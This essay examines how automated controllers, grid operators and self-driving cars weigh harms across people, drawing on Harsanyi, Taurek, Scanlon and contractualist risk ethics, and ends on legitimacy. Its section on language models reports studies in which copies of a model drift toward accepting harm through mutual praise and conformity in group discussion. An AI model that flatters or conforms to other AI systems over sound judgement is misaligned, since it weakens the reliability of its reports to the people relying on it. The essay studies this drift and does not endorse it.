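Both methods have a weakness that lends the argument some support. Suppose three districts each use 300 megawatts, and the operator may not take more than half of any district's power. The operator can free at most 450 megawatts, so in a shortage of 500 no plan meets the limit. Engineers often avoid this by replacing the limit with a penalty term in the sum, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. A protection can thus become a trade-off, and this would matter most in the worst emergencies. But the operator could instead raise the limit by the same amount for every district until a plan exists, which keeps the burden spread out.

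Strict rankings create a different pressure toward aggregation. If preventing injuries always comes before preventing delay, the program will allow any amount of delay to avoid a tiny chance of one injury. Designers who find this absurd will decide how much delay is as bad as one injury, and the program will again add harms together.

However, any agent with the power to affect several parties needs a way to compare harms, whether or not it is a central controller. The middle car in the three-car model has to compare harm to itself with harm to two other cars, so it needs a method as much as a fleet controller would.

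### Who finds sums easy

Totals are easy to measure. A grid operator can infer the overall shortage from one frequency reading, but needs data on every household to find the worst-off one. Totals can also be easier to compute, as with travel times on road networks.

But sums are convenient with or without a centre because they split into separate terms. Devices such as the water heaters can each deal with their own term and still reach the lowest total together. A max-min rule doesn't split so neatly, because whether a household is the worst-off depends on how all the others are doing. Somebody usually has to collect that information and compare households, so a max-min rule is most practical with a centre. If ease of computation decides which objective a system uses, sums should be at least as common among independent machines as in control rooms.

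(Independent devices can get part of the way if a regulator gives them cost curves that rise very steeply. The formula would still be a sum, but not of the losses themselves.)

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published the theorem in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns choices between lotteries, meaning plans whose outcomes are uncertain but have known probabilities, for a fixed group of people. It has three conditions:

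- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility. There is a number uᵢ(x) for how good outcome x is for person i, and the person prefers the lottery with the highest average of these numbers, weighted by probability.
- The controller also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using a score W and the same probabilities.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the controller.

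It follows that

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

for some fixed weights a and a constant b. If the controller must also side with anyone who has a preference when nobody has the opposite one, the weights can all be positive. The reasoning is short. The third condition means that the controller's score can depend only on the people's expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries mixes everyone's expected utility in the same proportions, and it must mix the controller's score in those proportions too. A score that behaves this way has to be a weighted sum.

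An example shows how the conditions exclude a max-min rule. One plan tosses a coin to decide which of two households loses 10. Under another, each household loses 6 for certain. If the losses are in units that reflect each household's own attitude to risk, both households prefer the coin toss, because it gives each an expected loss of 5. A controller that judges every outcome by its worst-off household counts a loss of 10 however the coin lands, so it picks the plan that both households like less. If it applied max-min to the expected losses instead, it would choose the coin toss, but it would also rank the toss above both of its possible outcomes, which no one who maximizes expected utility can do.

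The economist Peter Diamond thought this last ranking was sensible. If two households have equal claims and only one can keep its power, tossing a coin seems fairer than just picking one. Under Harsanyi's conditions, with equal weights, the toss is no better than picking. Diamond concluded in 1967 that the second condition is too strong for choices made on behalf of a group. Anyone who sees a point in using lotteries to distribute unavoidable harm has reason to agree.

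There are other gaps between the theorem and its use in a control room. Harsanyi's uᵢ represents how a person ranks risks, and Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that this need not measure how well off the person is. The theorem doesn't set the weights, and making them equal requires a further assumption of impartiality and a common scale for comparing people. The theorem's conditions generally can't all hold when people disagree about the probabilities as well as the outcomes. Controllers also add up megawatts and minutes rather than utilities. Every plan for the power cut removes the same 300 megawatts, but the total harm ranges from 300 to 900, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify minimizing a physical total.

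The larger problem with using the theorem to explain drift is that it applies equally to a central controller and to a single car that affects three parties. It also concerns how a consistent chooser ought to rank plans, and engineers may choose objective functions for different reasons.

### Impartial officials and partial centres

Two philosophers have argued that people in public roles should pay more attention to overall results than people in private life should. Thomas Nagel, in *Ruthlessness in Public Life* (1978), holds that officials owe the public a stricter impartiality. A minister who gives his own child a public contract is corrupt, even though a father may favour his child in private life. Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), stresses that officials make general rules for people they have never met, and know how a policy will affect people on average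 but not how it will affect each one. They therefore know enough to compare totals, but often too little to make finer comparisons.

Goodin's description fits the state grid operator in Texas quite well, since it orders cuts without knowing which circuits feed hospitals. But the description depends on ignorance that technology can remove. A central operator that has a register of homes with ventilators can no longer claim to know only averages.

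Impartiality also doesn't require adding up harms and benefits across people. Equal turns, a fair lottery and a max-min rule all treat people alike. Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked what people would choose if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy. Harsanyi concluded that they would maximize average utility, while Rawls concluded that they would choose principles that give priority to the worst-off. Nagel himself held that there are limits on what officials may do to individuals for the sake of good results.

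Many central controllers are also not impartial. A robotaxi company can direct its whole fleet from one office and still owe its paying passengers more than it owes other road users. A public authority could require every independent car to count all road users equally. Impartiality depends on who sets a system's aim and whose interests that aim serves, and both central and independent systems can have a public role.

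### Where four systems decide, and what they aim at

The systems described earlier don't line up in the way that the argument would predict.

| System | Where the decision is made | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Middle car in the three-car model | In one car | Least weighted sum of harm |
| Frequency-responsive appliances | In each appliance | Least total cost to owners |
| Ration-by-schedule for landing slots | In a traffic management centre | Respect for the timetable |
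| Metropolis II drones, central version | In one planning authority | Fewest unsolved conflicts |

Machines can minimize a sum without a central coordinator, as the middle car does and as the appliances do by the thousands. A central coordinator can also work for decades without minimizing total cost, as ration-by-schedule shows.

Metropolis II is the only one of the four that directly compares central and independent decision-making. Central planning spread delay less evenly than independent drones did, which is consistent with the argument. But the two versions also had different objectives and airspaces, and nobody tested either version with a second objective, so the uneven delays could come from the objective, the airspace or where decisions were made.

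These four examples refute the claim that central systems must add up harms, and they give some reason to doubt that centralization is the main cause when they do. Four examples are too few to show how often designers choose this approach.

### Language models in groups

Experiments have also tested whether joint decisions lead to harsher trade-offs than solitary ones. The most relevant study, *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), tested six large language models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and QwQ. In this research, a utilitarian judgement is approval of harming someone when doing so produces the best overall result.

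Each model first rated moral dilemmas alone, on a scale from 1 (the decision is completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Then two or three copies of the same model discussed each dilemma for six rounds. The researchers instructed the copies to work toward a consensus and end every contribution with a rating. Afterwards each copy gave a final argument and rating in private. The researchers ran every trial three times.

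Across all the dilemmas, ratings were higher in groups, with a coefficient of 0.31. The shift came from personal dilemmas, in which someone directly harms a person to help others. The coefficient for these was 0.59, while impersonal dilemmas showed no significant change. The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so 0.59 means that being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.8. For example, if a model working alone rated a dilemma at least 5 in 30% of cases, a group would do so in about 44%.

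All six models shifted in the same direction, but by different amounts. The coefficient was 1.65 for Gemma 3, 1.23 for Qwen 3, and between 0.57 and 0.80 for the other four. GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. A later conference poster by Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues reports 0.64 for personal dilemmas and almost exactly zero for impersonal ones.

The poster illustrates the difference with a doctor who learns that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease and has no legal way to stop it. In the personal version, the doctor considers poisoning the patient. In the impersonal version, the doctor considers pressing a hospital override that ends the patient's life. Network control looks much more like the impersonal version, since a grid operator opens a switch and a flow manager changes a departure time without physically touching anyone. The study found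 no drift in this kind of dilemma, the closest to central control of a network. The models may have accepted the trade-off just as readily alone, so the result doesn't show that they were reluctant to make it.

A higher rating also doesn't always reflect an aggregate trade-off. In one sample discussion, an enemy doctor will kill both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one over. Two copies of a model gave successive ratings of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, each praising the other's reasoning. But the child handed over would have died anyway, so choosing saves one child without making the other's fate worse. Someone who rejects sacrificing the few for the many could still approve of that choice.

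The reasons for the shift are unclear. The researchers used a questionnaire that measures equal concern for everybody separately from willingness to use harm as a means. More equal concern would be welcome in a public controller, but more willingness to harm would be alarming. The 2025 preprint reports that equal concern rose in the pooled results, but the estimated change was negative for five of the six individual models. Willingness to harm rose significantly in five. On other tests, each model had a different profile.

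The shift seems to depend more on which models are in the group than on deciding together. According to the poster, pairs of different models became less utilitarian (−0.30), while pairs of identical models became more utilitarian (0.29) and pairs of different sizes much more so (1.40). When the researchers told both members of a pair to reason from duties and rules, discussion still moved them toward utilitarian ratings. When they told one to reason from duties and the other from consequences, the pair became less utilitarian. Copies of one model share their habits of reasoning, much as backup computers with the same software share its faults, so they can do little to correct each other.

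### Later tests of the models

No one seems to have directly replicated the group experiment yet, but two studies from 2026 bear on it. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) put each of seven models in a discussion with three copies of itself, each assigned to support or oppose the model's first answer. The two less capable models steadily lost confidence as more copies disagreed. The five more capable models held their view when two of the three copies disagreed, and some became more confident. When all three disagreed, the more capable models gave way in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the less capable ones.

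If the 2025 shift came from models conforming to one another, stronger models should show less of it. But Wang and Koch also found that models closed 30% to 50% of the gap when an opposing view was one or two points away, compared with only 7% to 24% when it was four or more. The newer models accepted a wider range of views than the older ones did. A discussion that climbs from 2 to 5 one point at a time consists entirely of small steps, so a model that resists a strongly opposed majority could still drift in a group with views similar to its own.

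The other study, Himmelreich's *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), found that a question's wording can affect how utilitarian a model appears. It repeated a 2025 experiment in which a reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. In the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five, most of the difference arose because GPT-4o refused to answer when asked "Should I…?" When Himmelreich asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models, each tested alone, converged on the utilitarian answer. In the footbridge dilemma, where stopping the trolley requires pushing someone in front of it, reasoning models did tend to be more utilitarian, but they often refused to answer or gave non-utilitarian answers.

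Single models already favour the trade-off in the standard impersonal case, so a controller built on one might make it from the start, without any drift. In the 2025 group study, only the group instructions, not the solo ones, asked for consensus and invited the model to adjust its opinion. That difference in wording alone might account for part of the shift.

### Human groups

The title of the 2025 study echoes earlier research on people, but the findings of that research are more mixed than the title suggests. In *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, Curseu, Fodor and colleagues gave 221 people ten dilemmas, first alone and then in small groups. The groups were more utilitarian than their members had been on average. Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, and found that groups paid more attention to consequences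 than individuals did, but were no less sensitive to moral norms and no more willing to act for the sake of acting.

Other experiments found the reverse. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 119 Japanese students about the trolley problem three times. The share who would divert the trolley fell from 52.9% after five seconds' thought to 43.7% with unlimited time, and to 37.0% when they answered individually after a group discussion. Students who didn't want to be responsible for a death were less likely to divert the trolley.

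Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, had groups of three Chinese friends agree on an answer. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of groups that would choose to act if groups had formed at random and decided by majority, with members voting as they had alone.

| | Would act, alone | Would act, in groups | Expected from majority vote |
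|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents, trolley | 77.4% | 84.6% | 87% |
| Adolescents, footbridge | 54.8% | 60.7% | 57% |
| Young adults, trolley | 45.5% | 35.5% | 43% |
| Young adults, footbridge | 24.2% | 3.0% | 15% |

In every row, the groups moved further in the direction that most individuals already leaned. The adolescents' changes were too small to be statistically significant, and simple voting would explain nearly all of them. The adults shifted much further than voting would produce, and only one of their 33 groups chose to push the man off the footbridge. Jiang and colleagues doubt that majorities explain the adults' shift, and suggest that adults are more aware of the trouble that acting could bring. They also note that they asked people what they themselves would do, whereas an earlier study with the opposite result asked people to judge somebody else's decision.

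In *Compromising on Moral Issues*, Germar reports two preregistered studies with ten dilemmas. They found evidence against the idea that groups are more utilitarian than individuals. Groups became more tolerant of both options and less inclined to call either one a duty, and they moved toward the majority's opinion. A pull toward the majority could reconcile much of this research. The direction of drift would then depend on the members, with groups becoming more utilitarian where most already lean that way and less so elsewhere.

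Nearly all these experiments concern killing one person to save several. The closest human parallel to rationing electricity or landing slots is a 2021 study by Ueshima and colleagues on sharing limited resources, which Keshmirian reviews in a doctoral thesis. After a short discussion, groups chose divisions that were less utilitarian and less equal than individuals' choices but better for the worst-off, so deciding together moved people toward something like a max-min rule.

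A committee that changes its view over six rounds of discussion is a poor model of a central optimizer, which applies its formula until someone changes the formula or the conditions around it.

### What would show real drift

To test the claim about designers, researchers would need a list of central and independent systems built for the same task, including each system's original objective. If objectives that sum harm were much more common among the central systems, and neither public ownership nor the type of harm explained the difference, that would support the claim.

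Detecting drift during use would require records of one system over several years. The best method would be to run every version of the software on a fixed set of test cases, such as a hundred past power shortages. If later versions increasingly chose the plan with the least total harm over plans that protected the worst-off, the system's aim would have shifted. Actual outcomes alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because a run of harder winters could make them more unequal even if the rule stayed the same. The test set should also include larger networks than the system started with, since a formula can behave differently at twenty times the size. Researchers would also have to follow independent systems over the same years to check whether a new law or a change in public opinion had shifted both.

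For small decisions that add up, the evidence would be a running record of how much harm each party has borne. Researchers would have to choose how much weight to give each party's harm before looking at the record. If any mixture of two possible plans is also possible, every plan that can't be improved for one party without hurting another minimizes some weighted sum of harms. If researchers chose the weights afterward, almost any sensible record would look like the result of minimizing such a sum.

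No published study seems to have tracked whether a central controller drifts toward aggregate trade-offs. The closest evidence is the history of landing slot allocation, which counts against such a drift because the 1998 reform replaced one ranking of flights with another and left methods for minimizing total cost almost unused.

Waymo's decision to reduce its remote checks after the San Francisco power cut is a more ambiguous case. Waymo accepted slightly more risk at dark junctions to keep roads clearer, which is an aggregate trade-off, and it did so as its system grew. But the change also moved decisions from remote staff to the cars, so the system became less centralized as it adopted this trade-off.

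## Whether minimizing total harm wrongs those who bear it

The moral case for accepting trade-offs like Waymo's is that each person counts equally and more harm is worse than less. If some harm is unavoidable, a system that allows more of it than necessary seems to treat the extra victims as if they didn't matter.

When the harms are equal, an argument associated with the philosopher Frances Kamm supports saving the greater number without adding up harms across people. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann alone or both Bob and Carl. If Ann and Bob matter equally, saving Ann is exactly as good as saving Bob. Saving Bob and Carl is better than saving only Bob, since it is better for Carl and worse for nobody. So saving Bob and Carl is better than saving Ann. The argument assumes that everyone faces the same harm, so it doesn't show that enough small losses can outweigh a death.

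### One death against five

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that the number of people harmed matters, even when each would suffer an equal harm. He imagines owning a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek replies that David could fairly ask "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose only his own life, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as David's. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give each an equal chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

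Taurek would therefore reject the first step of Kamm's argument. He thinks saving Ann is better for Ann and saving Bob is better for Bob, and that there is no common scale on which the two outcomes are equally good. Adding Carl doesn't change that.

Taurek's supporting argument is weaker. If the drug belonged to David, he would be allowed to keep it, and Taurek infers that a third party may give it to him. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examines the same inference in a case where a bystander can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Taurek accepts that the bystander may save the arm, since its owner would be allowed to. Parfit asks whether any difference between the two could give the bystander a duty that the owner lacks. One obvious difference is that the owner would lose his own arm by saving the other stranger's life, which may excuse him without excusing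 anyone else.

Philosophers who object to adding up harms across people have found other reasons to save the five. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is right only if it is permitted by a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. If a rescuer tossed a coin to decide between saving one person and saving two, the second person in the pair could object that his presence had made no difference. Henning, in *Numbers without aggregation*, starts from the claim that everyone affected should have a say in the rescue, and if all six voted for their own survival, the five would win.

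Taurek himself allows numbers to count if people have agreed to it. In his example, a Coast Guard captain can reach only one end of a threatened island, using a ship that belongs to all the islanders. If none of them knew where they would be when disaster struck, they could all accept a rule of saving the larger group, because it would give each the best chance. With six people split five and one, the rule gives each person a five in six chance of survival, compared with one in two for a coin toss.

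### A million short outages against one ventilator

Suppose a grid operator can cut off a million homes for ten minutes each or one small circuit for ten hours. Someone on that circuit depends on a ventilator with a four-hour battery, and nobody can reach them in time. If the objective function counts a death as equal to 500,000 ten-minute outages, minimizing total harm means cutting off the circuit and letting that person die. Assigning a higher figure to the death could protect the person in this case, but a large enough number of outages would still outweigh it.

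The best-known objection to minimizing total harm comes from John Rawls, who wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". One person can sensibly accept a painful hour at the dentist for years without toothache, because the same person gets the benefit. In the outage case, the benefit is spread across a million other people, and no single person receives all of it. But Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, so his objection doesn't supply a rule for emergencies.

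In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician named Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his. Comparing complaints one by one also protects the person with the ventilator.

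Some philosophers, including Alex Voorhoeve, take a middle position and add up only those claims serious enough to compete with the strongest one. On this view, five deaths outweigh one death, but no number of short outages does, which fits most people's judgements about both cases. It is difficult to decide which claims are serious enough, because harms differ in severity by small degrees. If many lost legs can outweigh a death, and many broken legs can outweigh a lost leg, it is awkward to say that no number of broken legs can outweigh a death.

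The example also understates the harm of outages. Some people will fall on dark stairs or crash at unlit junctions. If a ten-minute outage carries a one in a million chance of killing somebody in each home, cutting off a million homes will kill one person on average. The operator would then be choosing between a death it can foresee in a particular home and one that could happen in any of the million.

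### Before and after anyone knows who loses

Contractualists disagree about whether to judge policies that impose such risks ex ante, by the prospects they give each person before anyone knows who will be harmed, or ex post, by what happens to the people they harm. Frick (2015) defends the ex ante approach in *Contractualism and social risk*. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

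| | Effect | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child lives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a 0.1% chance of dying | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| Vaccine 3 | 1,000 known children die | Certain death | Death |

The ex post approach supports vaccine 1, because vaccine 2 is practically certain to kill somebody, while the ex ante approach supports vaccine 2. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's reasoning with numbers for a single child. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, vaccine 1 gives the child an expected value of 8 and vaccine 2 gives 9.99. Anyone who cared only about that child would choose vaccine 2, and the same is true for every other child. The doctors could tell even the parents of a child who died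 that vaccine 2 had been the best choice for that child on the information available.

The ex post approach has a serious practical problem. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are really forms of aggregation, and that the rest would forbid all action if people applied them to ordinary risks. A large enough road network or electricity grid will eventually kill someone, and that person's complaint is stronger than any complaint about slow travel or dark evenings.

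In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) use ex ante reasoning to defend allowing self-driving cars at all. They respond to the philosopher Patrick Lin, who worried about a hypothetical case in which such cars save 20,000 people a year but kill 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. They argue that the decision should be judged by each person's risk when it is made, just as advising a friend to fly rather than take a boat is still good advice if the plane happens to crash. If self-driving cars lower everyone's risk, they argue, allowing them is in everyone's interest, including that of the people the cars later kill.

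The same argument can support programming cars to minimize the number of victims once a crash is unavoidable. If nobody knows whether they will be among the few or the many, this programming lowers everyone's risk, so everyone has reason to accept it, even if they don't believe that lives can be added up.

But ex ante reasoning makes much depend on what people know. Rüger imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of reinforced glass. He will either shoot at the ordinary box and kill the hostage in it, or shoot at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with injuries that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everybody can see that a woman named Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists would save her. If the boxes are opaque and she could be in any of them, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary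 box and 9.52 if he shoots at the rest, so the ex ante approach lets her die. Rüger can't see why painting the boxes should change whether she is saved.

The same thing could happen in a control room. If the operator knows only that somebody on the small circuit needs a ventilator, and as far as the operator knows that could be any of a million customers, then cutting the circuit gives each customer a one-in-a-million risk of death. Many people would accept that risk to avoid an outage. Once the operator looks up the name, the same cut becomes unjustifiable, which would reward operators for not looking. Frick can partly answer this objection, because he excuses ignorance only where finding out would be more burdensome than anyone could fairly expect, and checking a register takes almost no effort.

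Others have looked for a position between the two. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by what people know. On that view, Zeta would presumably have her full complaint even if she were in an opaque box, since she was always going to die if the villain fired at it. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen counts both the harm people suffer and the risks they live under.

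### People who start with more of the risk

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin qualify their argument by saying that it could be a major ethical problem if self-driving cars raised the risk for some identifiable group. *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (Hevelke 2016) also lists higher risk for certain groups among the main issues raised by cars that minimize the number and severity of injuries.

Suppose that in a city of a million people, cars that never swerve towards pedestrians would lead to 20 deaths a year among passengers and 10 among people on foot. Cars that minimize victims sometimes hit one pedestrian to save several passengers, so they would lead to 10 and 14. Total deaths fall from 30 to 24. People who ride and walk an average amount have their yearly risk cut from 30 in a million to 24. But somebody who walks as much as the others and never travels by car goes from 10 in a million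 to 14, and can't regard the program as being in their interest. (If most cars carried one person and most pedestrians walked in groups, the passengers might be the losers instead.)

Taurek saw this problem in his island example. If most people live in the north, those in the south know in advance that the captain will always sail north, so the rule of saving the larger group gives them almost nothing for their share of the ship. Taurek thinks they could fairly hold out for a more equal rule, a lower payment or compensation. The northerners could force them to comply, which he says would at least be less hypocritical than calling it morality.

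A household whose circuit the relays always cut first is in a similar position, except that it gains something. Suppose that without relays the grid would collapse twice in ten years, leaving everyone without power for 20 hours in total. With relays it never collapses, and households on the first circuits lose power for 10 hours while the average household loses it for 4. Everyone is better off than without relays, but the first households lose power for 6 hours more than they would if households took turns. Whether a policy lowers everybody's risk therefore depends on what it is compared with, and a household can accept load shedding while objecting to its place in the order.

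Compensation might meet this objection when the loss is a freezer of spoiled food, but it does little for someone who has died. It is also unclear whether ex ante contractualism can explain why victims should be compensated at all. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that in many cases it can't, because if a risk was justified to everyone beforehand, those it harms have no complaint.

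### What a car owes its passengers

So far every rescuer has stood in the same relation to everyone at risk. A car has a special relation to its passengers, who have entrusted themselves to it and paid its maker. Taurek thinks a private person may save a friend instead of five strangers, but the captain of a Coast Guard ship may not, because the ship belongs equally to everyone it might save. A privately owned car is more like the private rescuer, and a controller run by a public authority is more like the captain.

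The comparison with Taurek's private rescuer is limited because he withholds help from strangers, while a car that swerves to save its passengers may run a stranger over. A contract between a passenger and a manufacturer can't reduce what either of them owes to a pedestrian who never signed it. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asks whether a car should expose its passengers to a small risk to protect others from an equal or greater one. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) considers how much safer everyone would eventually be if cars minimized harm instead of always protecting their occupants, and how this would affect people who continue to travel in human-driven cars.

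In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) try to build limited partiality into a crash program with their Ethical Valence Theory. They give every road user a claim to safety that grows with the severity of the possible injury. Each road user also has a valence, a rank meant to reflect whom the public would most want to protect. A "moral profile" then settles conflicts between passengers and everyone else. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts its passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

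In one worked example, a car with three people aboard must hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian ranks highest, followed by the people in the oncoming car.

| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 metres per second | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 metres per second | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, the supposedly altruistic car runs over the pedestrian and the egoistic one doesn't. Every option at that speed would severely harm everyone, and each profile no longer protects the party it protected at the lower speed. In the worst crashes, users who chose a profile by its name could get the opposite of what they expected.

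Evans and colleagues don't allow the car to add claims together, which is their concession to Scanlon. Numbers return in the valences, however, because a group with more high-ranking members takes precedence over one with fewer. (Ranking people by age, as the example does, also runs into legal objections.)

Here too, the choice that minimizes total harm depends on how their figures are added. At 15 metres per second, adding the expected harm to the three road users gives 14.2 if the car hits the wall and 16.7 if it hits the pedestrian, so it should hit the wall. Counting each person in the vehicles separately gives 39.5 for the wall and 23.3 for the pedestrian, so it should hit the pedestrian. The utilitarian rule in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) adds harm in the first way, so a full bus would count the same as a car with only a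 driver.

### Whether car 2 may hit car 1

In the second three-car example, car 2 causes slightly less total harm by braking gently and hitting car 1 at about 4.6 metres per second than by braking fully and letting car 3 hit it at about 5.2 metres per second.

Car 2's own passengers may fare better if it brakes fully. Evans and colleagues use a threshold for severe injury of 7.78 metres per second in a frontal collision and 10.56 in one from behind. If car 2 brakes gently, it collides with car 1, and the impact is 59% of the threshold for car 2 and 44% for car 1. If it brakes fully, car 3 hits it from behind, and the impact is 49% of the threshold for car 2 and 67% for car 3. A share of a threshold is only a rough measure of harm, but by this measure a car that favoured its passengers would brake fully, and one that minimized the total would still brake gently.

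In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) would decide the matter without comparing total harm. Their work grew out of Ford's policy of always following the law, according to team member J. Christian Gerdes in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*. They treat driving as a social contract in which each driver owes every other road user a duty of care. An automated car may break a traffic rule to avoid an imminent collision, such as by crossing a lane marking, but it may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. It may not swerve into a cyclist who was riding safely in order to avoid two pedestrians who stepped into the road.

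On this view, car 2 should probably brake fully. Drivers have a duty to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front, and Florida courts, for instance, presume that the rear driver in a rear-end crash was negligent. Car 2 fails in that duty if it hits car 1, but if car 3 hits car 2, the failure is more likely car 3's.

The rule has advantages. Other people can predict what the car will do, nobody has to put a value on lives, and a careful driver doesn't become a target because hitting them would cause less harm. But the rule fits this case less well than the cyclist's. Neither car 1 nor car 3 is a bystander, and car 2 owes care to both. An unexpected stop by the front vehicle can rebut the Florida presumption, and car 2, unlike a human driver, has radio data showing that braking fully will cause a crash.

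D'Amato and colleagues also count any collision as harm, regardless of severity. If car 3 were a motorcycle and car 1 a heavy lorry, a strict reading would still require car 2 to brake fully and be hit by the motorcyclist, even if it could bump the lorry at walking pace instead. Avoiding the need to weigh harms does not justify treating these outcomes alike. A more reasonable version would keep the ban on drawing in outsiders but let the car compare harms among those already involved.

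### A controller that drives both cars

In the earlier example of cars A and B, B can spare A a much worse crash by scraping a barrier. An independent B that stays in its lane does nothing to A, and its owner can say that B didn't cause the danger A was in. A central controller has no such defence, because it is driving both cars and will steer at least one of them into a collision whatever it chooses.

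Philippa Foot drew this distinction when she introduced the trolley problem in 1967. Her driver must steer the trolley into one person or five, so he will kill somebody either way. Foot thought he should kill as few as possible. A bystander at a switch is in a different position, because doing nothing would only let people die. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom D'Amato and colleagues cite in support of individual rights, argued in 1985 that the bystander may still divert the trolley, but she changed her mind in 2008.

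A controller that sends every car a new path several times a second resembles Foot's driver. One path can hardly count as natural and the others as interference when the controller sets them all. Minimizing harm is therefore easier to justify for the controller than for B acting alone, even with the same formula and the same result, so what people are owed can depend on where the decision is made. This argument is not conclusive, because B was in no danger until the controller moved it, and B's passengers may feel that they were used to solve A's problem. They have more reason to accept the move if they are as likely to be in A on another day.

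Load shedding is easier to defend. Without it, the whole grid might collapse and the customers the operator cuts off would lose power anyway, so they are usually no worse off. Their remaining complaint is that the operator could have chosen somebody else.

### How Germans would share the risk

Most surveys on the ethics of self-driving cars ask who should die in an unavoidable crash. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, instead asked people in Germany to distribute small risks in ordinary traffic. Each participant saw a picture of a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and could move the car to any of 99 positions. The closer the car came to one of the road users, the more likely it was to hit them, and any collision would kill everybody involved. A crash was least likely when the car was in the middle position.

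The researchers used 29 versions, with one to five people in the neighbouring cars. In some, a cyclist replaced the car on the right. The self-driving car was either empty or had the participant aboard. The sample of 4,104 people was meant to represent the country, but only the 1,807 who correctly answered two questions about the set-up took part. Each participant judged one version.

On average, participants moved the car away from the fuller vehicle, accepting a higher chance of a crash to make the worst crash less likely. The regression results imply that when one neighbouring vehicle carried five people and the other carried one, participants left the fuller vehicle about 9 more steps of room than when the numbers were equal. Those who imagined themselves aboard the car left about 8 more steps, although moving off-centre made their own death more likely. The difference between the two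 groups was not statistically significant. Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than they gave a car with one person in it.

Earlier surveys found that people approve of cars that minimize deaths but would rather ride in one that protects them above everyone else. Krügel and Uhl suggest that this conflict may be weaker when the danger is a small risk instead of certain death. In a follow-up test, 50 of 57 participants correctly picked the middle position as the safest for themselves, which supports this reading. Still, participants risked nothing by moving a car on a screen, and a buyer choosing between two real cars might be less generous. More than half of the original sample also failed the questions, so the results may not represent Germans as well as intended.

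The 8 or 9 steps are a compromise, well short of moving the car as far as possible from the larger group. Krügel and Uhl suggest that training a driving program on such answers could be a way to build consensus. But an average can hide objections, and participants judged the scene only as observers or as passengers in the self-driving car. Nobody had to imagine being alone in the car it moved towards, though that person has the most reason to object.

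## Legitimacy: who may decide who is harmed

Suppose automated cars keep closer to a car with one occupant than to a full one. The lone occupant might agree that this makes the roads safer on average and still ask who had the right to decide it. Legitimacy is the right to impose a decision on people, including those who disagree with it. It differs from correctness. If a grid operator with legal authority relies on an old estimate and blacks out district A when blacking out district B would have done less harm, the decision is legitimate but mistaken. A hacker who broke into the control room and blacked out B instead would have made the correct decision without having the right to make it.

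Whether a decision-maker has that right depends on several things:

- Did a body that can speak for the people affected authorize it to distribute harm?
- Could people know the rule beforehand?
- Do those who bear the harm get reasons?
- Can they contest the decision before somebody with the power to change it?
- Does an identifiable person or organization answer for the result?

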